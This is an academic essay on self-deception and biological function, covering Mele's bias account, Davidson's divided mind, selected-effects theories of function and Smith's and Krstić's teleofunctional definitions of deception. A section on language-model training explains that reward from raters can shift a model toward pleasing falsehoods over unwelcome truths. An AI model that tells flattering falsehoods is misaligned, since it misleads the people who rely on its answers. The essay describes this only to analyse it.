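# Self-deception as biased cognition selected for its effects, in people and in trained AI models

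## Self-deception and the problem of intention

Self-deception is a motivated error in which a person adopts or keeps a false belief, despite having evidence against it, because of something he wants or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) adds that he may behave as if partly aware of the truth. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything else, including whether self-deception is intentional and whether natural selection favoured the tendency or it arose as a side effect.

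The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a much-used example in *Real self-deception* (1997). Sid is very fond of Roz, a college classmate he often studies with, and he wants her to love him. Roz refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get so that he will keep pursuing her and prove that his love comes close to hers. He takes her refusals as evidence of her love, and ends up believing, falsely, that she loves him.

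Sid has all the information he needs, and he isn't stupid. Without the desire he would easily see what a refusal means, so an account of self-deception has to explain how a wish can distort the way someone interprets evidence. It also has to justify the word "deception", because many people hold foolish beliefs about those they admire, and we don't say that all of them have deceived themselves. And if Sid has deceived himself, he is somehow both the deceiver and the person deceived.

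### The interpersonal model and its two paradoxes

The traditional approach models self-deception on one person deceiving another. A liar knows that some claim is false and intentionally gets a victim to believe it. An intention here is a state of an agent that represents a goal and guides the choice of means to it. Intending involves more than wanting. A father may want to take his daughter to a dance and his son to a film on the same night, but he intends only the outing he has settled on.

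The model is attractive because it separates self-deception from ordinary error and explains why people hold self-deceivers responsible. But it implies that Sid knows Roz does not love him and sets out to convince himself that she does, which produces two paradoxes.

The static paradox concerns Sid's state of mind. As deceiver he believes that Roz does not love him, and as victim he believes that she does, apparently at the same time. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, distinguish two descriptions of this state. It is contradictory to say that Sid both believes and does not believe that Roz loves him, but it is consistent to say that he believes she loves him and also believes she does not, since a person can hold each belief without ever believing the two together. Even so, it is hard to imagine anyone holding both beliefs in full awareness.

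The dynamic paradox concerns the process of self-deception. If deceiving is always intentional, and if people always know what they are intentionally doing, then Sid knows that he is trying to fool himself. Tricks seldom work on people who know exactly what the trickster is doing. Sid would have to interpret Roz's refusal as flirtation while knowing that he was doing so to give himself a false belief.

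Some psychologists thought an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim had shown people holding two contradictory beliefs at once. Gur and Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some listeners wrongly denied that a voice was their own, yet showed the bodily reactions that go with recognising it, such as changes in the skin's electrical response. Mele doubts that a skin response amounts to a belief. He also points out that another team got similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the listeners may have been reacting only to a familiar voice. His reply seems fair. The experiment does not establish that anyone holds both beliefs at once, though it remains possible that someone does.

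A few philosophers, including Mary Haight and David Kipp, have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Most think it is too common for that to be true, so they try to identify which assumption behind the conclusion should be given up.

### Dividing the self-deceiver

Intentionalist accounts, on which self-deceivers intend to bring about their own belief, separate the self that deceives from the self that is deceived, for example by time. Sorensen (1985), in *Self-deception and scattered events*, treated self-deception as one complex event spread over a period, and held that paradox arises only if we mistake part of the event for the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and forges diary entries and emails, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators come a year later, she reads her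 forgeries and sincerely believes she is innocent. She believed the truth at first and a falsehood later, but never had to believe both at once.

Bermúdez (2000), in *Self-deception, intentions, and contradictory beliefs*, added that people can stop being aware of an intention while they are still carrying it out. In a commentary printed with Mele's article, he also argued that self-deceivers need only aim to believe a certain thing, whether or not it is true. They may even remember this aim afterwards and still trust the belief, because they think the evidence was so overwhelming that they would have believed it anyway.

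People may be able to deceive their later selves in this way. Mele gives the example of Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing this is untrue, and believes it when he finds the entry weeks later. By then Ike is reasonably trusting a misleading document, whereas Sid misreads evidence against his belief as he encounters it. Dividing the self-deceiver over time therefore avoids contradiction only by turning to cases where the tension between belief and evidence has gone. Donald Davidson, himself an intentionalist, declined to count such cases as pure self-deception, partly because the original intention no longer sustains the belief. *Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?* (Scott-Kakures, 2012) goes further and argues that even these schemers do not deceive themselves intentionally, whatever they planned.

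Davidson's own answer was that the mind is divided. On his account, a person believes on good evidence that something is probably true, and this belief moves him to act to make himself believe the opposite, perhaps only by turning his attention away from the evidence. He then holds both beliefs, kept apart by a boundary in his mind. So Sid would understand, in some part of his mind, what Roz's refusals mean, and that would be why he looks for a kinder interpretation. David Pears divided the mind more sharply, treating the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency.

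Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, argues that such a part must have deception as a goal, believe the contrary of what it conveys, pass information to the main system, and know what the main system already knows, which would make it nearly a second person. Critics have also warned of a regress, in which sub-selves deceive themselves and so need sub-selves of their own. The regress arises only if the parts are complex enough to deceive themselves, and Davidson's boundary between attitudes does not obviously create such parts. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, raises an objection that is harder to answer. If one part of Sid deceives another part, then Sid has not deceived *himself*, and the account does not explain self-deception.

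There are also "twisted" cases, such as the jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, even though he badly wants her to be faithful. It is not clear why he would intend to believe that.

None of this shows that hidden intentions are impossible. Mele grants that the idea makes sense but sees no evidence that such intentions operate in ordinary cases. Some later psychological research, which is disputed, suggests that people can pursue goals flexibly without awareness. If it holds up, intentionalists will not need to posit mental processes as unusual as their critics suppose.

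### Bias without a plan

On a deflationary account, self-deception is belief biased by motivation, with no intention to deceive. Mele reaches this view by rejecting the assumptions about deceiving that create the paradoxes. He once mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on his desk. In one dictionary sense, he deceived his son, because he caused him to believe something false. But he believed what he said and did not intend to deceive him.

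Ordinary habits of thought produce the self-deception that intentionalists attribute to a plan. People give more weight to vivid information than to dull information, whatever they want. They rely on what comes easily to mind, and when they test a hypothesis they tend to look for instances that confirm it. A desire can trigger these habits. Because Sid wants Roz to love him, he tests the hypothesis that she does, and the signs that fit it stand out to him.

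Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, adds a theory that people demand more confidence before accepting a claim if they would especially hate to accept it wrongly. He takes it, with some qualifications, from the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. If Sid dreads wrongly giving up on Roz more than he dreads wrongly hoping, he will accept the hopeful conclusion on thinner evidence than the gloomy one, and he need not know that he is doing so. For the jealous husband, trusting an unfaithful wife may be the error he can least bear, so he settles too quickly on her guilt. The theory has an advantage over intentionalism here, because intentionalism struggles to explain the husband's case.

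An experiment by Ziva Kunda gives the general picture some support. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and slightly in the opposite direction. In another study, where the reported danger was modest, the heavy-consuming women were no more sceptical than the others. This is what one would expect if threat affects how people weigh evidence. The results don't rule out a hidden intention, but they can be explained without one.

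Mele offers six conditions that are together sufficient for a person, S, to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p:

1. The belief that p is false.
2. S's treatment of data that bear on the truth of p, or at least seem to, shows a motivational bias.
3. This biased treatment causes S to acquire the belief, and does so in a "nondeviant" way, which excludes freak chains of events.
4. The data S possesses at the time give more support to not-p than to p.
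5. S consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. S arrives at the belief through "reflective, critical reasoning", and is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

The conditions are not meant to be necessary. A campaign worker who hopes that her candidate is not sexist may search so selectively that the evidence she finds supports that hope. Mele would still call her self-deceived, though she does not meet condition 4.

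He added conditions 5 and 6 in 2012 in response to critics. Several philosophers had insisted that self-deception involves some inner tension, such as a nagging doubt, so condition 5 requires it. Condition 6 excludes cases like that of a hungry cat that mistakes a noise for the sound of food going into her bowl. If cats have beliefs, hers is false and partly caused by her hunger, but hardly anyone would call her self-deceived. Sid, as described, meets the first four conditions. Whether he meets the other two depends on whether he has doubts and how much he has reasoned about Roz.

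Wishful thinking is closely related to self-deception. A wishful thinker believes something wholly or largely because he wants it to be true, without adequate evidence for it, but typically without strong evidence against it either. If Sid had decided that Roz loved him before he ever asked her out, that would have been wishful thinking. To believe it after her refusals, he has to discount the evidence they provide. Intentionalists usually say that self-deception involves an intention that wishful thinking lacks. For Mele, the two may differ only in how much contrary evidence the person faces, in which case there is no sharp line between them.

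Krstić objects that this reasoning lets mere mistakes count as deception. He agrees that Sid's belief is not an accident, since bias produced it, but he distinguishes accidents from mistakes. A man who fires at his own donkey and hits his neighbour's because the animal moved has had an accident, while a man who shoots his neighbour's donkey believing it is his own has made a mistake. On Krstić's view, Sid is like the second man, because he misreads the data and takes a false belief for a true one.

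The argument is too quick as it stands, because every victim of deception takes a false belief for a true one, including the victim of an accomplished liar. A better argument is that a liar intends his words to produce the false belief, whereas nothing in the six conditions is intended to produce Sid's false belief or is there in order to produce it. Condition 5 adds a doubt, and condition 6 adds a further error, about his own reasoning. Mele can fall back on the weak dictionary sense of "deceive", and then part of the disagreement is about a word. But it is still a factual question whether Sid's rosy reading is just something that happens when a person wants something badly, or whether something in his mind has the function of producing such readings.

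A mechanism can have the function of misleading without anyone having intended it. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female insects, and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen. The orchid intends nothing, but its flowers have their present form because earlier flowers fooled earlier males, so the male's error is not just an accident or a mistake on his part. A mechanism in a human mind might likewise have the function of misleading the person whose mind it is. False belief produced by such a mechanism is *purposive distortion*, whether or not anyone intends it. When a desire skews belief but nothing has the function of misleading, the distortion is *merely motivated*. Teleofunctional accounts, such as those proposed by David Livingstone Smith and by Krstić, define self-deception by mechanisms that have the function of misleading. These accounts may explain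 how self-deception can be a kind of deception without the plan that caused the paradoxes.

### How a language model is trained

Like evolution, the training of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, shapes something according to how well it performs and can leave behind tendencies that nobody designed. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. At the start of training, the weights are largely random, and so are the predictions.

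In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. After each batch, the training program calculates an error score, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each shift has little effect, but over a vast number of them the model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and whatever else improves prediction, including common human errors.

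A model trained only in this way continues text; it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, which is called fine-tuning. They often begin with examples of good answers, which the model learns to predict as before, and then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model answers many prompts, and each answer gets a score from human raters, from a second model trained to imitate their preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually depends on what the model writes. The internal processing that led to the answer changes too, but only through its effect on the score. If raters prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, the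 weights shift towards whatever produced the falsehood.

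## How selection gives a mechanism a purpose

Orchid flowers fool insects because earlier flowers that did so left more descendants. Many philosophers of biology think that a trait gets its purpose from this kind of history. On their view, called the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection produced or preserved it.

Suppose a few zebras in an ancestral herd have stripes and the rest have plain coats. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, for reasons biologists don't yet fully understand, so they bite the striped zebras less. Those zebras leave more offspring, the offspring inherit the stripes, and stripes become common. Deterring flies is therefore part of the reason zebras have stripes, which makes it the stripes' function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses this case, from the biologist Tim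 Caro and his colleagues, to solve an old puzzle about how an effect can explain its own cause. The puzzle arises because a zebra has its stripes before they deter any flies. Garson's solution is that the zebra has stripes partly because its ancestors' stripes deterred flies.

Larry Wright came close to this idea in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. But Wright did not mean this "because" to refer to the past. Millikan objected in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that he never explained how a truth about what something does now could cause it to be there now. Under her own historical definition, an item has a function F, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that performed F and it exists because they performed it.

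Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended a definition similar to Millikan's but disagreed with her about what such a definition is supposed to do. Critics had pointed out that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so he can't have meant "the effect that selection favoured" by "function". Millikan replied that she was describing what functions are, not what people mean by the word, much as a chemist who says that water is H2O is describing what water is. Neander thought it was still useful to analyse the concept of function, provided that the concept was the one modern biologists use.

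### Function, accident and failure

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is a function of the heart because animals with good hearts survived because blood reached their tissues. The noise did nothing for them, so it is a by-product, even though it always accompanies pumping and doctors find it useful.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for* to capture this difference. He described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, because they get through, but selection *for* smallness, because their size lets them through. Similarly, there was selection of noisy hearts but selection for pumping. Only an effect that was selected for can be a function.

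Showing that people prone to self-deception had more children would not be enough to show that self-deception has a purpose. The habits that lead people astray, such as relying on whatever comes easily to mind, may have spread because they save time. Selection would then have favored minds that make self-serving mistakes, but not because of those mistakes.

Usefulness today does not make a function either. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why noses became common. Some philosophers reject this reliance on the past. *Rethinking Functions*, an essay on a philosophy blog, describes a rival account in which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival. On that account, a flattering belief that regularly helped people to cope could have a function whatever its origin. But a present benefit doesn't explain why the belief is there. We need that explanation to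 know whether a mind contains anything that exists in order to mislead, so the historical theory suits this question better.

Under the theory, a trait can also keep its function after it becomes useless or harmful. Many versions count only fairly recent selection, so a trait can eventually lose its function, though it is hard to say when. A trait can also have a function without being widespread. Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of males look like females. Selection can hold a trait at a very low frequency, so self-deception could have a function even if only some people deceived themselves.

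Millikan thinks that the strongest reason for looking to history is that things can fail to do what they are for. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. Its history settles what it is supposed to do, and its present condition settles whether it can. A can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener, whereas a piece of driftwood in the shape of an oar is not a defective oar. Failure may even be the usual outcome, since most displays by which animals court a mate may attract nobody. (The reliance on history has odd results too: an exact copy of a person that formed by chance would have a heart with no function.)

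"Supposed to" does not imply approval here. If a mechanism in a man's mind has the function of giving him too high an opinion of himself, it works properly when he overrates himself and malfunctions when it lets him see himself accurately, even if his life improves as a result.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, which it eats, but in a laboratory it will snap just as readily at a pellet. Philosophers have argued over this case for decades because some of them hope to explain what mental states are about in terms of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys this project. These philosophers have to decide what the function of the frog's visual system is, because the system makes a mistake about the pellet if its function is to detect flies, but not if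 its function is to detect small dark moving things.

Evolutionary history doesn't seem to settle whether the frog's snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, the two were nearly always the same event, so no frog had more offspring by doing one without the other. Sober's distinction doesn't help much here, because it separated the heart's pumping from its thumping on the grounds that thumping contributed nothing, whereas both descriptions of the frog's prey describe something that mattered. The frog snapped because the thing was small, dark and moving, and the frog benefited because the thing was food. The philosophers Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths concluded that such cases involve "a genuine indeterminacy, but a harmless one", since each description of the function is correct at its own level.

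This problem may be harmless in frogs, but it threatens the idea of a mechanism for self-deception. Suppose our ancestors did well if they thought well of themselves, and their opinions of themselves were usually too high. Was there selection for having a high opinion of oneself, or for having a false one? A high opinion presumably gives someone confidence whether or not it is true, which suggests that its falsity, like the colour of Sober's balls, was not selected for.

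A good reply to this is that an unbiased mind would also produce a high opinion when the evidence supported one. Selection depends on differences between variants, and the biased mind differs from the unbiased one only when its opinion goes beyond the evidence, so any advantage it has must come from those cases. Still, this reply establishes only selection for opinions higher than the evidence warrants. Most of these will be false, but a few may be true by luck.

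### Proximal and distal functions

The frog's case belongs to a wider problem, because most traits have a chain of effects. By beating, the heart circulates blood, which brings nutrients to cells and so helps to keep the animal alive. The beating is the proximal effect and the others are distal. Selection favoured hearts because of the whole chain, and most theorists, including Millikan and Neander, have allowed that any link in it can count as the heart's function, depending on what one is trying to explain.

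Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that only the first link in a trait's chain of effects is its function. The first link is what the trait does directly, rather than by doing something else. Circulating blood requires arteries, veins and enough blood as well as a heart, so it is a function of the whole circulatory system. On their view, the later effects in the heart's own chain are benefits of the heart performing its function.

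One of their arguments is that the parts of a body are supposed to do different things. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, the liver and lungs would have the same function. But this isn't obviously absurd, since organs could share a distal function while each has its own proximal function.

Fagerberg and Garson's argument from repair is stronger. If a blocked fallopian tube prevents a female mammal from conceiving, her ovaries have also failed to bring about a pregnancy, but there is nothing wrong with them. To find the faulty part, one has to ask which part is failing at its own immediate task. Likewise, an animal's heart is not diseased just because the animal never meets a mate. Neander, who supplied the fallopian tube example, concluded more modestly that a trait has many functions but malfunctions only if it cannot perform the most immediate one. Fagerberg and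 Garson find this unnecessarily complicated. Perhaps it is, but it gives the right answer about the ovaries, so the example doesn't require giving up distal functions.

Scientists speak as if there were distal functions. Most physiologists would say that a motor neuron's function is to contract a muscle, although the neuron only releases a chemical, acetylcholine. Fagerberg and Garson treat this as shorthand for a longer statement about the neuron's function and its benefits. Some philosophers also have theoretical reasons for wanting distal functions. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, point out that one can sometimes group a system's physical states in more than one way, so it is unclear which computation the system is performing. When necessary, they use distal functions to settle the question.

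The dispute matters for which effects of a bias count as its functions. Suppose a bias makes a man overrate his abilities, and the confidence this gives him impresses people and wins him allies. If distal functions exist, gaining allies is a function of the bias, and misleading him may look like only a means to it. On Fagerberg and Garson's view, gaining allies is merely a benefit, and the function lies near the start of the chain, where he forms his inflated opinion of himself. If he fools himself but impresses nobody, the bias has done all it is supposed to do on their view, but has failed at one of its functions on the view that distal functions exist.

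For purposive distortion, though, it matters more whether misleading the man is a step in the causal chain. People who accept distal functions also accept proximal ones, so they can agree that the bias has the function of misleading him if it gains him allies *by* misleading him. They should deny this if the bias benefits him in some other way. Suppose that an inherited temperament makes people both energetic and unrealistic, and that only the energy wins them allies. Their false beliefs are then a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

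Anyone who defines self-deception by function also has to say which part of the mind has that function, and this is difficult on Fagerberg and Garson's view. A bias may produce a false belief by doing something simpler, such as drawing attention away from unwelcome evidence. On their view, drawing attention away would then be the bias's function, and the false belief would already be a distal effect. They could still assign the function of misleading to a larger system, as they assign circulation to the heart and blood vessels together. But then someone would have to show that the mind contains such a system and that selection favoured it for misleading.

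It is also hard to tell from a person's errors whether a mechanism has the function of misleading. Fagerberg and Garson consider someone who hallucinates a conversation behind a closed door and concludes that there are people in the next room. They think his belief-forming mechanism is working properly on bad input. So a false belief need not come from a mechanism that is faulty or has the function of misleading.

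An accurate belief does not settle whether a bias has the function of skewing belief, either. Many traits have the function of doing something only in response to a signal, as the womb has the function of carrying a foetus only after fertilisation. A bias might have the function of skewing belief only when the evidence is threatening. Kunda's caffeine results would fit such a bias, but they would fit distortion that is merely motivated equally well.

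### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Sid's belief that Roz loves him and the particular excuses he makes for her refusals are new, so natural selection cannot have favoured them. They can still have functions under the second part of Millikan's definition. An item can have a *derived* function if it comes from a device that has a function of its own and normally performs that function by producing items of this sort.

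Fagerberg and Garson explain the idea with a Polaroid camera, whose function is to produce an image of whatever is in front of it. If someone points it at a sunset, it acquires the more specific function of producing an image of that sunset, and the image derives a function from the camera's. Similarly, if Sid has a mechanism whose function is to produce comforting beliefs against the evidence, his belief about Roz can have a derived function, even though nobody has held that belief before. *Selection is Inescapable*, a defence of the selected-effects theory, suggests that artifacts may also derive their functions from their designers' intentions, which have their own selection history. So something can have a function and also be the product of an intention.

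Learning by trial and error can also create functions. An animal in a cage runs, jumps and pulls a lever, more or less at random. Pulling the lever produces food, so the animal begins to pull it more often than it runs or jumps. As with the zebras, one variant becomes more common because of its effect. Millikan regards each pull of the lever as a copy of earlier pulls, so lever-pulling acquires the function of producing food.

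Garson doubts that the animal copies anything. It may keep one disposition while others fade. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, are a clearer example because they have no offspring but last for different lengths of time. Garson therefore extends the theory to things that persist without reproducing. In the wording that Bourrat (2021) quotes, an activity is a trait's function if it "contributed to its differential reproduction, or to its differential retention, within a population". Differential reproduction means that one variant leaves more copies than another, and differential retention means that it lasts longer. Garson's main argument is that philosophers accepted the original theory because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction. Differential retention also explains both, so he thinks they have no good reason to insist on copying.

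Critics reply that this would give functions to rocks. On a beach with hard and soft rocks, the soft ones erode first, until only hard ones remain. The hard rocks last because they are hard, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson's definition therefore requires a population, which *Functions and Populations* defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. One rock's hardness makes little difference to how long its neighbours last, while synapses can compete, so that one survives at another's expense.

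Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends Millikan's approach to traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime. Derived functions come from a mechanism that already has a function, whereas on Garson's theory learning can create functions that don't derive from earlier ones. This difference may matter little in practice for humans, since natural selection presumably shaped our capacity to learn. It could matter more for a language model, if its training counts as selection.

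On Garson's theory, a habit of self-deception can acquire a function even if natural selection never favoured self-deception. He gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one does. Suppose that Sid, as a boy, sometimes sulked when other children snubbed him and sometimes persuaded himself that they were only shy. Persuading himself relieved his distress sooner, so he did it more often and sulked less. The two responses affected each other's chances of lasting, because a boy who has explained a snub away has little reason to sulk about it. If the false interpretation brought the relief, and the habit lasted because of that relief, then misleading Sid could be one of the habit's functions. If he felt better only because he had spent a few minutes alone, the false interpretation would be a by-product.

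## Two definitions of self-deception by function

David Livingstone Smith and Vladimir Krstić both define self-deception by function, and both start from plants and animals that deceive without intending anything. Smith places the function in a part of the person's mind, while Krstić places it in something the person does. This difference leads them to disagree about who is self-deceived.

### The orchid and the wasp

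*Self-Deception: A Teleofunctional Approach* (Smith, 2014) argues that existing theories generate paradoxes, are empirically implausible, or fail to distinguish self-deception from other kinds of motivated irrationality. Smith's alternative begins with the mirror orchid, whose flower has a glossy blue patch fringed with reddish hair and smells like the female of a certain wasp. A male wasp that tries to mate with the flower picks up pollen and leaves some on the next flower he tries to mate with. Smith calls this kind of deception subintentional, because it has a purpose even though the orchid has no intentions.

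Krstić quotes the general definition that Smith gives. In it, a "character" is a trait of an organism and a "purpose" is a function. One organism, O1, deceives another, O2, if and only if:

1. O2 has a character, C, whose purpose is to represent some feature of O2's world accurately.
2. O1 has a character, C*, whose purpose is to make C misrepresent that feature.
3. C* makes C misrepresent the feature by carrying out this purpose.

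In the orchid's case, C is the system in the male wasp that detects mates, and C* is the look and smell of the flower.

The victim must have something that is supposed to represent the world and can get it wrong. Orchid pollen may also stick to a hiker's sleeve, but the orchid doesn't deceive the sleeve, because no part of a sleeve is supposed to represent anything. The deceiver must have something that exists in order to mislead. Males of one Australian beetle species try to mate with brown beer bottles, which resemble very large females. The bottle misleads the beetle as thoroughly as the orchid misleads the wasp, but this isn't deception, because nobody made the bottles brown in order to fool beetles.

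The deceptive trait must also work the way it is supposed to. Suppose sunlight reflects off the orchid's blue patch and dazzles a passing male wasp, who then mistakes a dead leaf for a female. The patch has caused his mate-detecting system to go wrong, but this isn't deception because the patch's function is not to dazzle wasps.

The definition has the same problem as the case of the frog and the pellet. If the function of the wasp's system is to detect anything with a certain smell and sheen, it has detected the flower correctly, and the orchid has not deceived the wasp. For Smith's definition to count this as deception, the system's function must be to detect females. That seems reasonable, because earlier males left offspring only when they tried to mate with a female. But we still have to choose between these two descriptions first, and the choice may be harder for whatever part of the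 mind forms a person's opinion of themselves.

### One organism as deceiver and victim

This definition covers self-deception when O1 and O2 are the same organism. A person deceives himself if his mind has a tracking component, whose function is to represent some matter accurately, and a distorting component, whose function is to make the tracking component misrepresent it. The distorting component must also succeed in causing the misrepresentation by performing its function.

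Krstić describes a friend who often fails at his job but keeps bragging that he is great at it, and who may blame his failures on his boss. On Smith's account, this friend is self-deceived if something in him has the function of keeping an accurate record of how well he does things, and something else has the function of corrupting that record.

The friend can deceive himself without believing that he is bad at his job, just as the orchid can deceive a wasp without believing that it is a flower. He therefore need not hold contradictory beliefs, and he has no plan that he must hide from himself. The account may also escape Krstić's objection to divided minds, that a person hasn't deceived *himself* if one part of him deceives another. When an orchid deceives a wasp, we say that the deceiver is the orchid, not its petals, and the victim is the wasp, not its antennae. In the same way, the friend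 is both deceiver and victim because both components belong to him, and neither component needs beliefs or goals of its own.

Even so, the distorting component has to act at the right times. It should corrupt the record of the friend's failures and leave his successes alone, which seems to require knowing which are which. The University of New England's *David Livingstone Smith publishes article in 'Philosophia'* notes that Smith's model draws on inhibitory processes in the body, such as the negative feedback that regulates thyroid hormones. The pituitary gland releases a hormone that makes the thyroid gland release its own hormones, and high enough levels of these make the pituitary release less. So one part of the body can restrain another by responding to a chemical level, without knowing anything. A distorting component might respond to rising distress in a similar way.

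The comparison is imperfect because thyroid hormones don't make the pituitary get anything wrong. It is supposed to release less when their level is high. Inhibition by itself also only stops a component from registering something, which produces ignorance, whereas Smith's definition requires misrepresentation. A man who never notices his failures doesn't necessarily believe he is great at his job. But selective inhibition can turn ignorance into misrepresentation. If it suppresses the friend's failures but not his successes, even a careful count of what remains will make him look excellent.

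The friend also differs from the wasp in how his situation could have evolved. Lehtonen (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled the joint evolution of deceivers and their victims. If deception harms the victims, selection may favour victims that discriminate better, and then better mimics. Orchids can keep benefiting from deception that harms wasps because orchids and wasps have separate descendants. The friend's two components don't compete in this way, because the same children can inherit both. If the distortion only harmed people like him, selection should have weakened the component that causes it. Such a component could therefore hardly have spread by natural selection unless misleading its owner helped him or his relatives enough to outweigh the harm from the error.

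Smith claims that his theory can also separate self-deception from wishful thinking, using the function of misleading where intentionalists use intention. Suppose a woman feels sure that her lottery ticket will win, simply because she wants it to. She is thinking wishfully if nothing in her has the function of making her misjudge the odds, whereas the friend is self-deceived if something in him has the function of making him misjudge his work. For Mele, the difference may depend on how much contrary evidence each of them has to discount, but for Smith it doesn't. Neither of them could notice this difference in function. If selection turned out to have favoured hopes like the woman's because they mislead, she would be self-deceived too.

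### Defining deception by its payoffs

Krstić also moves from animals to people, but starts with a dispute about how to define deception in general. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, point out that philosophers face a dilemma. A definition that requires an intention to deceive excludes fireflies, but one that doesn't needs another way to distinguish deception from error. Biologists usually appeal to payoffs. In a typical definition, a deceptive signal carries false information, benefits the sender and harms the receiver, though some biologists drop the requirement of harm.

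The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential version. He measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

where P(q) is the probability of *q* before the signal and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. When a male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes, a willing female on the ground flashes back. Suppose that the chance of finding such a female at a certain spot is 1 in 8, but rises to 1 in 2 when the right reply comes from there. The reply has made her four times as likely, so it carries log₂ 4, or 2, bits of information about her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes imitate the reply and eat the males that come down. When one of them does so, the reply has raised the probability of something false, and Skyrms counts this as misinformation.

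Skyrms's definition of deception requires more than misinformation. The sender must also do better than she would if the receiver made his best response to the facts, and he must do worse. Because some replies come from predators, even an honest female's reply makes a predator more likely than before, which is misinformation when no predator is there. Her reply isn't deceptive, though, because flying down to her is already the male's best response, so she does no better. A predator that replies does better, because the male's best response would be to stay away.

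This definition makes self-deception impossible for a single person. Suppose the boastful friend is both sender and receiver, with one set of payoffs. The response that is best for him as receiver is also best for him as sender, so he can't gain by misleading himself. Dropping the harm requirement makes no difference, because he already fails the benefit requirement. One could give separate payoffs to different parts of him, but that would bring back the divided self. One could also say that a false belief benefits him in a way that acting on the truth never could, perhaps by impressing other people, but Skyrms's simple model leaves this out because its payoffs depend only on the state of the world and what the receiver does.

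Artiga and Paternotte reject the standard definition for other reasons. They accept that deceivers usually gain and victims usually lose, but deny that deception requires this. They also deny that all deceivers send signals. Passion flowers grow imitation butterfly eggs, which deter butterflies whose caterpillars would eat the plant. A fish in Lake Malawi plays dead and then attacks the small scavengers that approach. On one widely used definition, a signal works because the receiver's response to it also evolved. The scavengers did not evolve to approach fish that are playing dead, so by this definition the fish deceives them without signalling.

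Their own definition, as Krstić reports it, is that a state of the world is deceptive if and only if it misleads and has the function of misleading someone or of keeping them from acquiring a particular piece of information. This definition uses function in place of payoffs. Krstić gives the example of Kitui, a low-ranking vervet monkey who tends to give the leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join his group. The other monkeys flee into the trees and the stranger stays out. If Kitui had mistaken a bush for a leopard, his call would still have misled the others, but he would not have deceived them, because misleading them would not have been the call's function.

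Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge that their account overlaps with Smith's. But they don't require the victim to have a component whose function is accuracy, and they allow for ignorance as well as error. Suppose something in the friend had the function of keeping his failures from his attention and did nothing else. It might well count as deceptive under their definition, but it wouldn't under Smith's unless some component misrepresented the friend's abilities.

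### Fireflies and belladonna

Krstić builds on this definition by separating the function of a deceptive behaviour from its result. A western hognose snake that fails to scare off a predator plays dead: it convulses, rolls onto its back, and lies with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. The result is that the predator leaves. Playing dead achieves this only by misleading the predator, and misleading is its function. Krstić holds that an organism deceives by behaving in a certain way if the behaviour brings about some result by misleading, has the function of misleading in that context, and therefore helps to mislead someone. He mentions the context because the same behaviour can have different functions, as when an actor plays dead on stage without deceiving anyone.

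A deceiver can therefore seek the result without knowing how it comes about. The *Photuris* female flashes because flashing tends to bring food down to her. She need not know that the male takes her for a mate.

Krstić thinks people can be in the same position. In Renaissance Venice, some women used belladonna extract to dilate their pupils, which they thought made them prettier. According to Krstić, dilated pupils look attractive because people's pupils dilate most when they are looking at someone who arouses them. A man who saw the women's eyes got the false impression, without being aware of it, that they were sexually receptive. The women couldn't have known this, because it took modern studies to discover it. They succeeded in looking attractive by misleading people, though they never intended to mislead anyone.

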